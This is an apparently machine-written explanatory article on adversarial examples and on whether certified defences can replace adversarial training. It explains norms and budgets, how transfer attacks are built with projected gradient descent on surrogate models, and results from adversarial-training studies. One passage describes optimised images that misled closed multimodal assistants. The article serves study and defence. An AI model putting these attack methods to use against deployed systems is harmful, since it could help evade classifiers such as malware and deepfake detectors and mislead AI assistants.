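# Can certified and provably secure defences replace adversarial training when the attacker's model is unknown?

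## Adversarial examples, what attackers know, and two kinds of defence

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err, usually by a change that a person would not notice. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture's pixel values and output one label from a fixed list. Developers have mostly defended these models with adversarial training, in which they attack their own model during training and teach it to label the altered inputs correctly. A certified defence instead provides a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's output. Whether such proofs can replace adversarial training depends on what the attacker knows and can change.

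The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then computed which direction of change in each pixel value would increase the network's error, and moved every value that way by .007. On the scale GoogLeNet uses, that is the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The label became "gibbon" at 99.3% confidence, though the picture looked the same to a human eye (the figures are in a caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the image).

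*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first work on fooling spam filters to 2004. Modern research began with two independent discoveries in 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, published in 2013 and posted online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) got malicious PDF files past malware detectors by using the slope of the detector's score to decide how to alter the files. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They also noticed that an image altered to fool one network often fools another trained separately.

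These changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy to zero with changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

Goodfellow and colleagues used simple arithmetic to explain why small changes chosen by an attacker affect a model more than random noise does. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a step of .007 shifts the sum by more than a thousand times m, although no pixel visibly changes. Random noise pushes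 some terms up and others down, so most of it cancels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for this effect to matter. Nobody has a complete explanation, and other researchers emphasise that networks rely on patterns that can predict labels well without matching anything people perceive.

### Measuring the change

A change to an image is a list of numbers δ, one for each pixel value, and researchers measure its size with a norm. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest entry, ignoring sign. If an image has only four values and they change by 0.03, 0, −0.04 and 0, the ℓ2 norm of the change is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.04.

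The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker is assumed to make, measured in a stated norm. The attacker may submit the four-value image above under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04, but not under an ℓ2 budget of 0.04.

The choice of norm matters more as images grow. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the widely used CIFAR-10 test set, has 3,072 values. A common ℓ∞ budget for it is 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets every value move by eight of the 255 steps in an image file. Using that budget in full produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows little more than two steps per value if the change is spread evenly, but half the full range if it is concentrated on one value. Each budget therefore allows changes that the other forbids, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and ε.

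Researchers set these budgets small so that the change stays imperceptible, and the budgets have no other justification. Biggio and colleagues needed a different budget for PDF files, where deleting an object can corrupt the document but adding one is easy. They let the attacker only add keywords and capped the total number added. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a file past their linear detector.

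### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. Few real attackers have this access. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly because they are the worst case, and a defence that withstands them should also withstand weaker attacks.

A query-based attacker sees only the target's answers, so it submits an image, observes the answer, adjusts the image and tries again. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers whose internals the attacker cannot see, sorts query-based attackers by what the target's interface returns: a bare label, confidence scores for the top few labels, or scores for all of them. Withholding the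 scores may be weaker protection than it looks, because an existing attack that used only the label mostly beat one that Suya and colleagues built to use the top label's score.

That leaves the attacker who cannot query at all before striking, or prefers not to. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author with no way to consult the victim's detector. Such an attacker works on a surrogate, a different model that is fully visible, and submits the finished input to the target. This is a transfer attack. (Much of the literature uses "black-box" for both query-based and transfer attacks, and some attackers combine them.)

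Biggio and colleagues had already tested a version of this in 2013. Their attacker knew which features the PDF detector counted and what type of model it was, but had neither the model nor its training data. Attacks built using a surrogate trained on 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector's developers had used, were only slightly less successful than attacks built with full knowledge. In the main experiment, the target had labelled those 100 files, which is a form of query access, but the true labels worked about as well.

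A company that keeps its weights secret is therefore still exposed. Running the model on its own servers, limiting queries and hiding confidence scores do not interfere with an attack that someone builds on another model. The attacker does not have to train this surrogate, because capable image models are free to download. In a related case from Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, researchers trained a shadow model of the email filter made by the security company Proofpoint and used what they learned to evade the real one.

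The same weakness affects the large commercial models of 2026, which take images as well as text. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) optimised images on several public CLIP models, which score how well a picture matches a piece of text, and the images then misled closed production systems. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described the original and the altered picture of one computer-generated woman as two different people. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) queried the closed models only after it had finished optimising on surrogates. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports the highest recent success rate, an average of 66.7% against three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000 image pairs per model.

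Those percentages depend on a success threshold that the experimenters choose. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, the rates fell as the threshold got stricter, in many cases to nearly zero at the strictest settings. The changes are also not always invisible. In *Laundering AI Authority*, every model, when asked which of two pictures had been manipulated, picked the right one from its visible noise. Transfer also gets harder when the surrogate's training data has little in common with the target's. Secrecy therefore makes attacks harder, but it is a poor defence to rely on.

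### Two meanings of "unknown attacker"

An unknown attacker may be one whose surrogate model and algorithm are unknown. In this case, the defender has decided which changes to guard against, such as every change within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but does not know how the attacker will search among them. The attacker might use one surrogate, twenty surrogates or an unpublished method. In every case, the submitted image lies in a set that the defender can specify in advance.

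The defender may also not know what kind of change the attacker will make, which is a much worse position. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, which found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. The identity-verification service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people in the second half of 2020. A small ε does not cover any of these attacks. Even shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, which a person would hardly notice, can turn a black value at the edge of an object white, a change of 255/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

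In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) accept the force of this criticism. They write that norm budgets impose limits that real attackers don't face, but also grant control over every pixel, which real attackers may lack. They defend the budgets as a minimum, arguing that a model that fails against tiny pixel changes is unfit for security-critical work, whatever else it can withstand.

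The answer to the main question depends on which of the two meanings applies. If only the surrogate and the algorithm are unknown, a certificate has a clear advantage because it covers every permitted change, however the attacker found it, while robustness from adversarial training has to carry over to attacks the developer never tried. The remaining questions are how many inputs the defender can certify, at what radius, and with how much loss of ordinary accuracy. If the kind of change is unknown, neither a certificate nor adversarial training within the same budget gives any guarantee outside the certified set, and only measurement can show which of the two models holds up better there.

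### Empirical and certified defences

An empirical defence is one whose strength people know only from attacking it. The standard example is adversarial training, which minimises the model's loss on the worst inputs an attack can find near each training example. Other empirical defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues recount how Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented thirteen published defences by designing an attack for each. Adversarial training is among the few approaches that have withstood such attacks, but it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs.

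A certified defence gives a guarantee that can be computed on the finished model for a particular input and radius. Some methods take a majority vote over the model's predictions on noisy copies of the input, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability rather than certainty. Others bound the network's possible outputs within the radius, or build the network so that its output cannot change faster than a known rate. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A heavily trained network may be very hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. A simple linear classifier is trivial to certify because an exact formula gives the input's distance from the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. A certificate also establishes only that the output is stable, so a model that misclassifies an image can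 be certified to give the same wrong answer for every image within the radius. Mangal and colleagues, who favour certification, conceded in 2023 that practitioners had not widely adopted it.

Three measurements let us compare the two kinds of defence. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried at a stated budget. Certified robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with a certificate at a stated radius.

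Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, for a clean accuracy of 90%. Attacks within the budget break 300 of the 900, so empirical robust accuracy is 60%. A certifier proves 450 of the 900 safe at a radius equal to the budget, so certified robust accuracy is 45%. The remaining 150 images have not been broken or proved safe. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 45% and 60%, and a better attack or a better certifier would narrow the gap.

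Empirical robust accuracy is thus an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and it depends on the attacks used to measure it. Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit classifier's error on their own one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9% by training against it, which makes an empirical robust accuracy of 82.1%. Adding further attacks to the test could only have lowered that number or left it unchanged. Similarly, a developer who tests only with transfer attacks may get an excellent result that collapses under a white-box attack or a better surrogate. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, since no future attack within the budget can push the model below it on those test images (for the voting methods, up to a small stated chance of error). When an adversarially trained model scores 60% and a certified one 45%, the first number is therefore an upper bound and the second a lower bound.

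## How attacks built on one model succeed against another

Most transfer attacks are variants of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts an image to make the surrogate's answer worse while keeping the total change within the perturbation budget.

### Building the attack

The attacker first needs a surrogate model that does the same job as the target. A classifier's loss is a number that grows as its answer moves away from the correct label. An attacker who knows the surrogate's parameters can compute the gradient of its loss for any image, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

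Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, describe an iterative attack that never queries the target. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and computes the gradient. The attacker then moves every pixel value one fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, projects the result back into the budget by resetting any value more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value, and repeats. Against ordinary classifiers, Wang and colleagues took ten steps of ε/4. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a pixel that is 100 in the original image, on the 0–255 scale, can end anywhere from 96 to 104, and a step to 105 is reset to 104. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker instead shrinks any overall change longer than ε to length ε. The attacker submits the version with the highest loss. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker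 lowers the loss for that label instead.

An attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate errs is usually making a mistake. The image then lies just past the surrogate's decision boundary, the surface where its predicted label changes, and the target's boundary may be slightly further out. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, therefore used the whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in its error.

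Plain PGD still tends to exploit quirks of the single surrogate. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) briefly reviews three common remedies. Momentum combines earlier gradients with the current one, so the attack's direction is less sensitive to local variations in the loss. Input transformations randomly shift, resize or blur the image before each gradient computation, which favours changes that work on many versions of the image. An ensemble averages over several surrogates, which favours changes that fool all of them.

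Attacks based on input transformations can transfer much better than plain PGD. Wang and colleagues built attacks on a standard ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and tested them on three other networks. At ε = 16/255, plain PGD succeeded 6.2% of the time on average, and a transformation-based attack 71.9%. At ε = 4/255, the figures were 2.8% and 14.3%.

Adding surrogate models helps the attacker only if they differ from one another. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives a theoretical reason: the attacker wants the surrogates' average weaknesses to match those of the likely targets, and a second surrogate with the same weaknesses as the first barely changes that average.

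### Why two models fail on the same input

Demontis and colleagues derived a simple formula for the damage a transferred attack does. They treated the target's loss as a straight slope near the original image, which is reasonable for small changes. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack then raises the target's loss by

ε × g × c

where g is the length of the target's loss gradient and c is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. If ε is 0.5 and g is 4, a white-box attacker, for whom c is 1, raises the loss by 2. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.3 raises it by 0.6. That may sound poor, but two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this surrogate is still some fifteen times better than random noise.

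The size of the gradient depends only on the target, so a defender can reduce it, for instance through regularisation, which penalises excessive complexity during training. The alignment depends on both models, so measuring it directly requires access to both. Demontis and colleagues added a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss. They defined it as the variance of the loss at the attack point across surrogates trained on different samples of the same data. If this variance is high, the weak spot the attacker found may exist only in that surrogate.

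The experiments used handwritten eights and nines, with 5,900 images for training the target and 5,900 others for training the surrogates. Attacks transferred more successfully when the surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the target's. Simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates had less variable losses, and attacks built on them transferred better on average, even when the surrogates were trained on a fifth of the data. The main findings also held for Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app. Attacks on digits even transferred to random forests, which are collections of decision trees and have no gradients. In one tree, a node separated eights from nines by checking whether a single pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

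However, a smoother surrogate is not always better. Zhang and colleagues found that smoothness can reduce alignment. Attacks transferred better from surrogates that had undergone mild adversarial training than from ordinary ones, but heavy adversarial training, which made the surrogates even smoother, reduced transfer again.

An image usually has many directions that raise the loss enough to change its label, and the gradient gives only the steepest. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many such directions can be at right angles to one another. They proved that if each direction needs to achieve only a fraction a of the steepest possible rise, there are up to 1/a² of them, so requiring a fifth of the steepest rise allows up to 25.

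On handwritten digits, about 44 such directions per image fooled a simple surrogate network, and about 25 of them also fooled a deeper target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. With convolutional networks, which are designed for images, the counts fell to about 15 and 2, though random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time. These results used an ℓ2 perturbation budget of 5. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, a change of that size shifts each pixel by 0.18 of the full range, which anyone would see. A smaller budget leaves fewer directions.

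Tramèr and colleagues also found that, in an adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary lay at an average distance of 1.64 from the original image, and the gap between the surrogate's and target's boundaries was only 0.32. An attacker who moves an image about a fifth further than is needed to cross the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's too.

Evidence for shared directions is weaker on harder images. *PubDef* (2023) analysed 264 attacks on each of three CIFAR-10 images and found some sign that attacks built on robustly trained surrogates lie in a low-dimensional space.

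The models seem to share a way of responding to pixels rather than an internal code. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), attacks on input images transferred between classifiers, but attacks that directly altered a network's internal activity harmed only that network, with occasional exceptions at the first layer. Attacks also do not always transfer between vulnerable models. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a variant of the digit set on which attacks did not transfer between linear and quadratic classifiers. A defender might therefore hope to prove that few attacks will transfer to a particular model.

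### A bound on transfer and what it requires

Yang and colleagues proved an upper bound of this kind in *TRS* (2021). For an attack that aims at one particular wrong label, it reads:

Pr(T = 1) ≤ (ξF + ξG) / (ℓmin − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

- F is the surrogate and G the target.
- T equals 1 when both models label the original image correctly and both give the altered image the label the attacker wanted. Pr(T = 1) is the probability of this for a randomly drawn image.
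- ξF and ξG are the two models' average losses on unaltered images.
- ℓmin is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's label on an unaltered image.
- ε is the perturbation budget in the ℓ2 norm.
- B is a ceiling on the length of either model's loss gradient, at any input.
- S is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients, at any input.
- β measures smoothness. Between any two inputs, neither model's gradient changes by more than β times the distance between them, so a smaller β means a smoother model.

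The bound holds only if the denominator is positive. (Read literally, ℓmin also covers images that really belong to the attacker's chosen class. A good model's loss on those is near zero and would make the denominator negative, so the minimum makes sense only over the images under attack.)

A defender who knows nothing about the surrogate can assume the worst about alignment and set S to 1. The square root becomes 1, and what remains is

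(ξF + ξG) / (ℓmin − 2εB − βε²)

Some invented values show how little gradient alignment changes the bound. Let both average losses be 0.1, with ℓmin = 5, ε = 0.5, B = 2 and β = 1. The bound is 0.2/2.75, or 7.3%, when the gradients are fully aligned (S = 1), 6.6% when they are at right angles everywhere (S = 0), and 5.3% when they are exactly opposed (S = −1). Steepness (B) matters much more. In the worst case, S = 1, doubling B to 4 raises the bound to 27%, and at B = 5 the denominator is negative, so there is no bound. Yang and colleagues also use a picture to show that two models can have gradients at right angles almost everywhere and still have boundaries so close together that attacks transfer.

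Assuming the worst case for S removes only one unknown. The surrogate's average loss is still in the numerator, B and β must hold for both the surrogate and the target, and ℓmin is a minimum over both. The defender can estimate the target's values, but the attacker chooses the surrogate, which need not be smooth. B and β have no upper limit over all possible surrogates, so a defender who does not know the surrogate cannot evaluate the bound.

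The probability also leaves out attacks that fool the target but not the surrogate, because T equals 1 only if both models give the wrong label. None of this was a problem for Yang and colleagues, who wanted to train several models that vote together and do not share weaknesses, because a developer who trains every model can control every term.

### Choosing surrogates to test against

Without a usable bound, a defender can still collect surrogate models, attack each one and test which attacks transfer to the target. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that such testing can never be complete, because it would have to find every region of harmful changes that the target shares with any possible surrogate, and each region can have some 25 dimensions. They also cite a proof that a related problem, fitting a simple classifier to data that contains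 outliers, is NP-complete, which makes a fast exact method very unlikely. That proof concerns corrupted training data, so it supports their conclusion only by analogy. The conclusion still holds, because the defender may always have missed a surrogate whose attacks transfer better.

One proposal is to test against a few surrogates, some very similar to the target and some very different, in the hope that they cover different regions. Similarity is measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA). The tester feeds the same images to both models and records, for each model, how alike its internal responses are for every pair of images. CKA compares the two tables and gives a score from 0 to 1. The score is high if each model responds similarly to two cat images and differently to a truck, even if the models' individual neurons have nothing in common.

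Cox and Bunzel suggest counting a surrogate as similar to the target at a CKA of about 0.55 or more and as dissimilar at about 0.35 or less. They recommend using at least three surrogates, preferably five or more, with at least one from each group. A statistical model would then estimate the overall risk from the results. Their paper reports no experiment. The thresholds come from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared 20 convolutional networks and found scores between 0.32 and 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each threshold is two standard deviations from the mean, so few pairs of networks would qualify.

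The idea that similar internal responses let attacks transfer between models has also been applied to language models. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a defence that trains a model to lower its CKA, a measure of this similarity, with another model on harmful prompts, so that attacks built on the other model might fail against it.

Klause and Bunzel's own results give this idea little support. They tested four kinds of correlation between CKA and transfer, and none held across networks and attacks. SqueezeNet, for example, was most similar to MNASNet, yet transfer between the two was among the lowest. A decision tree did better on some attacks. It predicted the success rate to within one percentage point in 96% of cases for targeted attacks that use only a model's answers, and in 91% for targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for very small changes. For all untargeted attacks together,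 it was that accurate in only 3.6% of cases, and its errors were larger than those from always guessing the average.

Even the good predictions are doubtful. The success rates of those attacks hardly varied between networks, although Klause and Bunzel found that low variation alone did not explain the accuracy. The tree also received each network's number of layers, from which it could have learned to recognise individual networks instead of using their similarity. Most attacks worked more often on other networks (over 90%) than on the network they were built for (87%), the reverse of the usual pattern. Cox and Bunzel overstate the result when they cite this study as having demonstrated that CKA can estimate attack success.

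In September 2026, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira published a larger and better-controlled test, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 detectors of fake faces, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They altered 2,000 fake images within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and tested attacks built on each detector against every other detector, 3,540 pairs in all. They used AutoAttack, a standard bundle of methods, and a Carlini–Wagner attack that averages over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. The table gives the rise in attack success, in percentage points, when surrogate and target share one property, with the others held fixed.

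| Shared property | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Similarity between models matters for transfer, but which kind matters most depends on the attack, and a single score such as CKA cannot reflect that. Attacks also don't always transfer between models with the same architecture. Wang and colleagues used plain PGD on a standard ResNet-50 to attack an adversarially trained one at ε = 4/255, and the attack succeeded 0.4% of the time.

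The average success rate across surrogates was a poor guide to risk. A surrogate picked at random succeeded 7.2% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.5% with the other attack. Mamede and colleagues then counted an image as broken if any attack from a pool of surrogates fooled the target. They left out every surrogate that shared the target's design or had been trained on all the fakes used to train the target, and the pool still succeeded on 64.5% of images. This part of the study supports Cox and Bunzel's advice to include dissimilar surrogates.

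The 64.5% is a ceiling for that pool, because an attacker without feedback would not know which version of an image to send. Excluding the similar surrogates left 30 or 40 per target, so two attacks produced 60 to 80 versions of each image. An attacker who can repost a fake video from new accounts could try them all, but one with a single attempt would do much worse. A defender who tests with one surrogate measures something close to that single-attempt success rate.

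## Adversarial training and training on surrogates

Adversarial training does not require the defender to collect surrogates. The defender attacks the model during training using the model's own gradients, which should give stronger attacks than an outsider's surrogate can. The defender can instead train only on attacks built on a few public models, which lowers clean accuracy much less but assumes a weaker attacker.

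### Attacking the model in training

Where ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples, adversarial training minimises it on the worst permitted version of each one. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, write the objective in the form that Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(fθ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the change to the image, fθ the network with parameters θ, L the loss, and E the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximisation over δ, and the defender solves the outer minimisation over θ.

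For a large network, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly at a reasonable cost, so developers approximate it with PGD, the attack that transfer attackers run on a surrogate. Training then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run several steps of PGD on each image, using the gradients of the model as it currently stands.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, with their correct labels.
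4. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower that loss.
5. Move to the next batch and attack again from scratch, because the parameters have changed.

The attack accounts for most of the computation, because ten steps of PGD need ten gradients for every one that updates the parameters. Awad and colleagues reduced this computation by using free adversarial training, which repeats each batch several times and each time updates both the images and the parameters with a single backward pass.

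PGD returns one permitted change, and the loss at that change cannot exceed the maximum over all permitted changes. The inner attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose PGD raises the loss on an image to 0.9, while some other change within the budget would raise it to 2.4. Training reduces the 0.9 and may leave the 2.4 alone. The loss of a neural network has many separate peaks, and PGD climbs whichever one is near its starting point. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. (Certified training, which a later section covers, minimises an upper bound on the loss instead.)

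Adversarial training can also fail if its inner attack is weak. According to *PubDef*, models trained against a one-step attack tend to end up with gradients that produce only weak attacks, so the training loss falls although the model is still easy to fool. A transfer attack can expose this because its gradients come from another model. Djilani and colleagues describe an early case where training with small perturbations hid a network's gradients, and attackers got past the defence by doubling their budget. Training with larger perturbations did improve robustness.

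If adversarial training computed the inner maximum exactly, the attacker's choice of surrogate would not matter on the training images, because every image a transfer attacker can submit is x + δ for some permitted δ. PGD only approximates this maximum, so the defender has to hope that robustness to the changes PGD found extends to the changes it missed, and that robustness on the training images extends to new images.

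RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks published defences by the accuracy they keep under white-box AutoAttack. It sets an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories. In the ImageNet ranking that Djilani and colleagues used, Swin-L, a transformer with 197 million parameters, ranked first at 59.56%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 ranked eighteenth at 34.96%. These figures date from that study, and the rankings change as researchers submit models.

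### How well adversarial training withstands transfer

Djilani and colleagues ran 13 attacks on two ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. They used 5,000 ImageNet images, limited perturbations to 4/255 in ℓ∞ norm, and counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's prediction. Nine attacks relied only on transfer from an ordinary WideResNet surrogate, two relied only on queries, and two, BASES and TREMBA, combined surrogates with queries. BASES attacks ten surrogates at once and uses the target's outputs to weight them. TREMBA trains a network to generate perturbations that fool four surrogates, then queries the target to search among the perturbations this network can produce.

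The table gives success rates in per cent for some of these attacks, at the standard budget and at four times that budget. "AT" marks the adversarially trained network.

| Attack | Ordinary, 4/255 | AT, 4/255 | Ordinary, 16/255 | AT, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | 57.8 | 1.5 | 88.8 | 10.5 |
| Random resizing and padding | 71.3 | 1.9 | 94.6 | 12.1 |
| Smoothed gradients | 43.6 | 2.3 | 83.5 | 15.6 |
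| LGV (many versions of one surrogate) | 90.1 | 1.3 | 99.7 | 15.2 |
| BASES | 81.1 | 2.8 | 99.6 | 13.8 |
| TREMBA | 89.6 | 3.6 | 99.8 | 32.7 |

(The paper's tables differ slightly for some attacks. Another one puts LGV at 2.9% against the adversarially trained network at 4/255.)

More computation barely helped the attacker. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, quadrupling the computation left BASES's success rate below 3% and raised TREMBA's only to 5.2%. At 16/255, taking five times as many steps raised LGV's from 15.2% to 16.4%. The larger perturbation budget helped far more than the extra steps, but attacks that relied on transfer alone still stayed under 20%.

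The most successful attack at 4/255 was Square, which uses no surrogate. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that worsen the target's score, using up to 1,000 queries. It succeeded on 79% of images against the ordinary network and 16% against the adversarially trained one, where white-box AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8%. Keeping the parameters secret therefore protected this defender considerably, as long as the attacker used ordinary surrogates.

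Djilani and colleagues then tested nine defended models from RobustBench. Models that did better against AutoAttack mostly did better against transfer attacks too. AutoAttack's success rate fell from 50.5% on the weakest model, a ResNet-18, to 26.0% on Swin-L, while the best pure transfer attack's rate fell from 2.3% to 1.1%. The differences among the top models were too small to matter. A defender can thus use white-box accuracy as a rough guide to transfer robustness.

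The model ranked second on the leaderboard, at 58.50%, was an exception. It combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one to recover clean accuracy. BASES succeeded against it 4.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% for Swin-L, and several transfer attacks did better against it than against the old ResNet-50. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network is responsible, because it resembles the surrogates that attackers use. These success rates are still low, but the attackers had made no effort to match the defence.

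### Attackers with adversarially trained surrogates

Anyone, including an attacker, can download the models on RobustBench. When Djilani and colleagues replaced the ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained one, the success rate of PGD with momentum rose from 0.5% to 8.9% against Swin-L and from 1.0% to 12.4% against the adversarially trained ResNet-18. BASES was the most successful attack on Swin-L, and its success rate rose from 1.26% to 12.55%.

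That last figure overstates how well attacks transfer, for two reasons. BASES queries the target, and its new ensemble included Swin-B, a smaller model of the same design from the same developers. An attacker facing an unknown private model may not have such a similar model. However, the highest rate against the ResNet-18 was 14.4%, from an attack that never queried the target and used a surrogate of a different design.

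Against the ordinary ResNet-50, the switch lowered attack success by an average of 35 percentage points, and for BASES from 81.1% to 17.9%. The reason seems to be gradient alignment, one of the main drivers of transfer identified in the previous section. Over 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets aligned more closely with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures and sizes were very different.

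*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested the same idea on a larger scale, with nine attacks and 181 models. It used RobustBench's budgets and never attacked a surrogate with examples made on that surrogate. The table shows the average drop in accuracy across the nine attacks, in percentage points. The ranges cover three defended surrogates: the weakest, the median and the strongest under white-box attack.

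| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 14.7–22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 7.2–9.0 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 5.4–8.2 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 3.4–4.4 |

Averages across the nine attacks understate what a competent attacker can do, because two of the attacks hardly worked on defended models. The best attack lowered the accuracy of defended CIFAR-10 models by 17.2 points and of defended ImageNet models by 8.2. With ordinary surrogates, the largest drops were 4.6 and 3.7 points. Most published evaluations use only ordinary surrogates, so they make adversarial training look safer than it is.

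Once a surrogate had some robustness, more of it made surprisingly little difference to how well attacks transferred. Fenaux and colleagues picked ten CIFAR-10 surrogates from the bottom to the top of the white-box ranking and found no strong correlation between rank and transfer for any attack, so an attacker doesn't need the best public model.

LGV is an exception in both studies. It retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking it. Djilani and colleagues found that robust accuracy had dropped to zero in the ten retrained networks they checked, so LGV was no longer using a robust surrogate. It gained little against most robust targets and remained strong against ordinary ones.

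Awad and colleagues trained 36 architectures themselves, so that each adversarially trained network had an ordinary counterpart. They attacked eight small surrogates and tested the resulting images on sixteen larger targets, using 2,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Adversarially trained targets kept 48.1% accuracy when the surrogates were ordinary and 13.2% when the surrogates were adversarially trained too. The targets would have made some of these errors without any attack, but the 35-point drop between the two cases can only come from the surrogates.

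In all three studies, an adversarially trained surrogate worked better against an adversarially trained target. Only Awad and colleagues found it better against ordinary targets as well, with accuracy falling to 26.6% instead of 32.9%. Their budget was four times the one the other teams used on ImageNet, and their attack was unusual in averaging gradients over copies of the image that brighten from black to the original. Either difference could explain their result, and nobody seems to have tested them separately. The other two studies' finding fits better with that of Zhang and colleagues, who found that heavy adversarial training of the surrogate reduced transfer.

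Since the attacker does best by matching the defence, a defender might try to hide whether the model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues calculated how much this would help by treating the choice of model as a game. For one attack on ImageNet, the defender's best strategy was to use an undefended model at random 21.5% of the time, which kept the expected error rate at 36.07%. If the attacker knew that the model was defended, the rate was 36.41%. Across all attacks and both datasets, secrecy about the defence lowered the error rate by at most about one percentage point, and often not at all, which is too little to plan around.

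### Training only on attacks from public models

*PubDef* assumes a more limited attacker, who can download any public model for the task and run any known attack on it, but cannot train a model or refine the attack through repeated queries. It justifies this restriction by arguing that secrecy and query limits can deal with the other attacks, but not with transfer attacks from public models, which take little effort.

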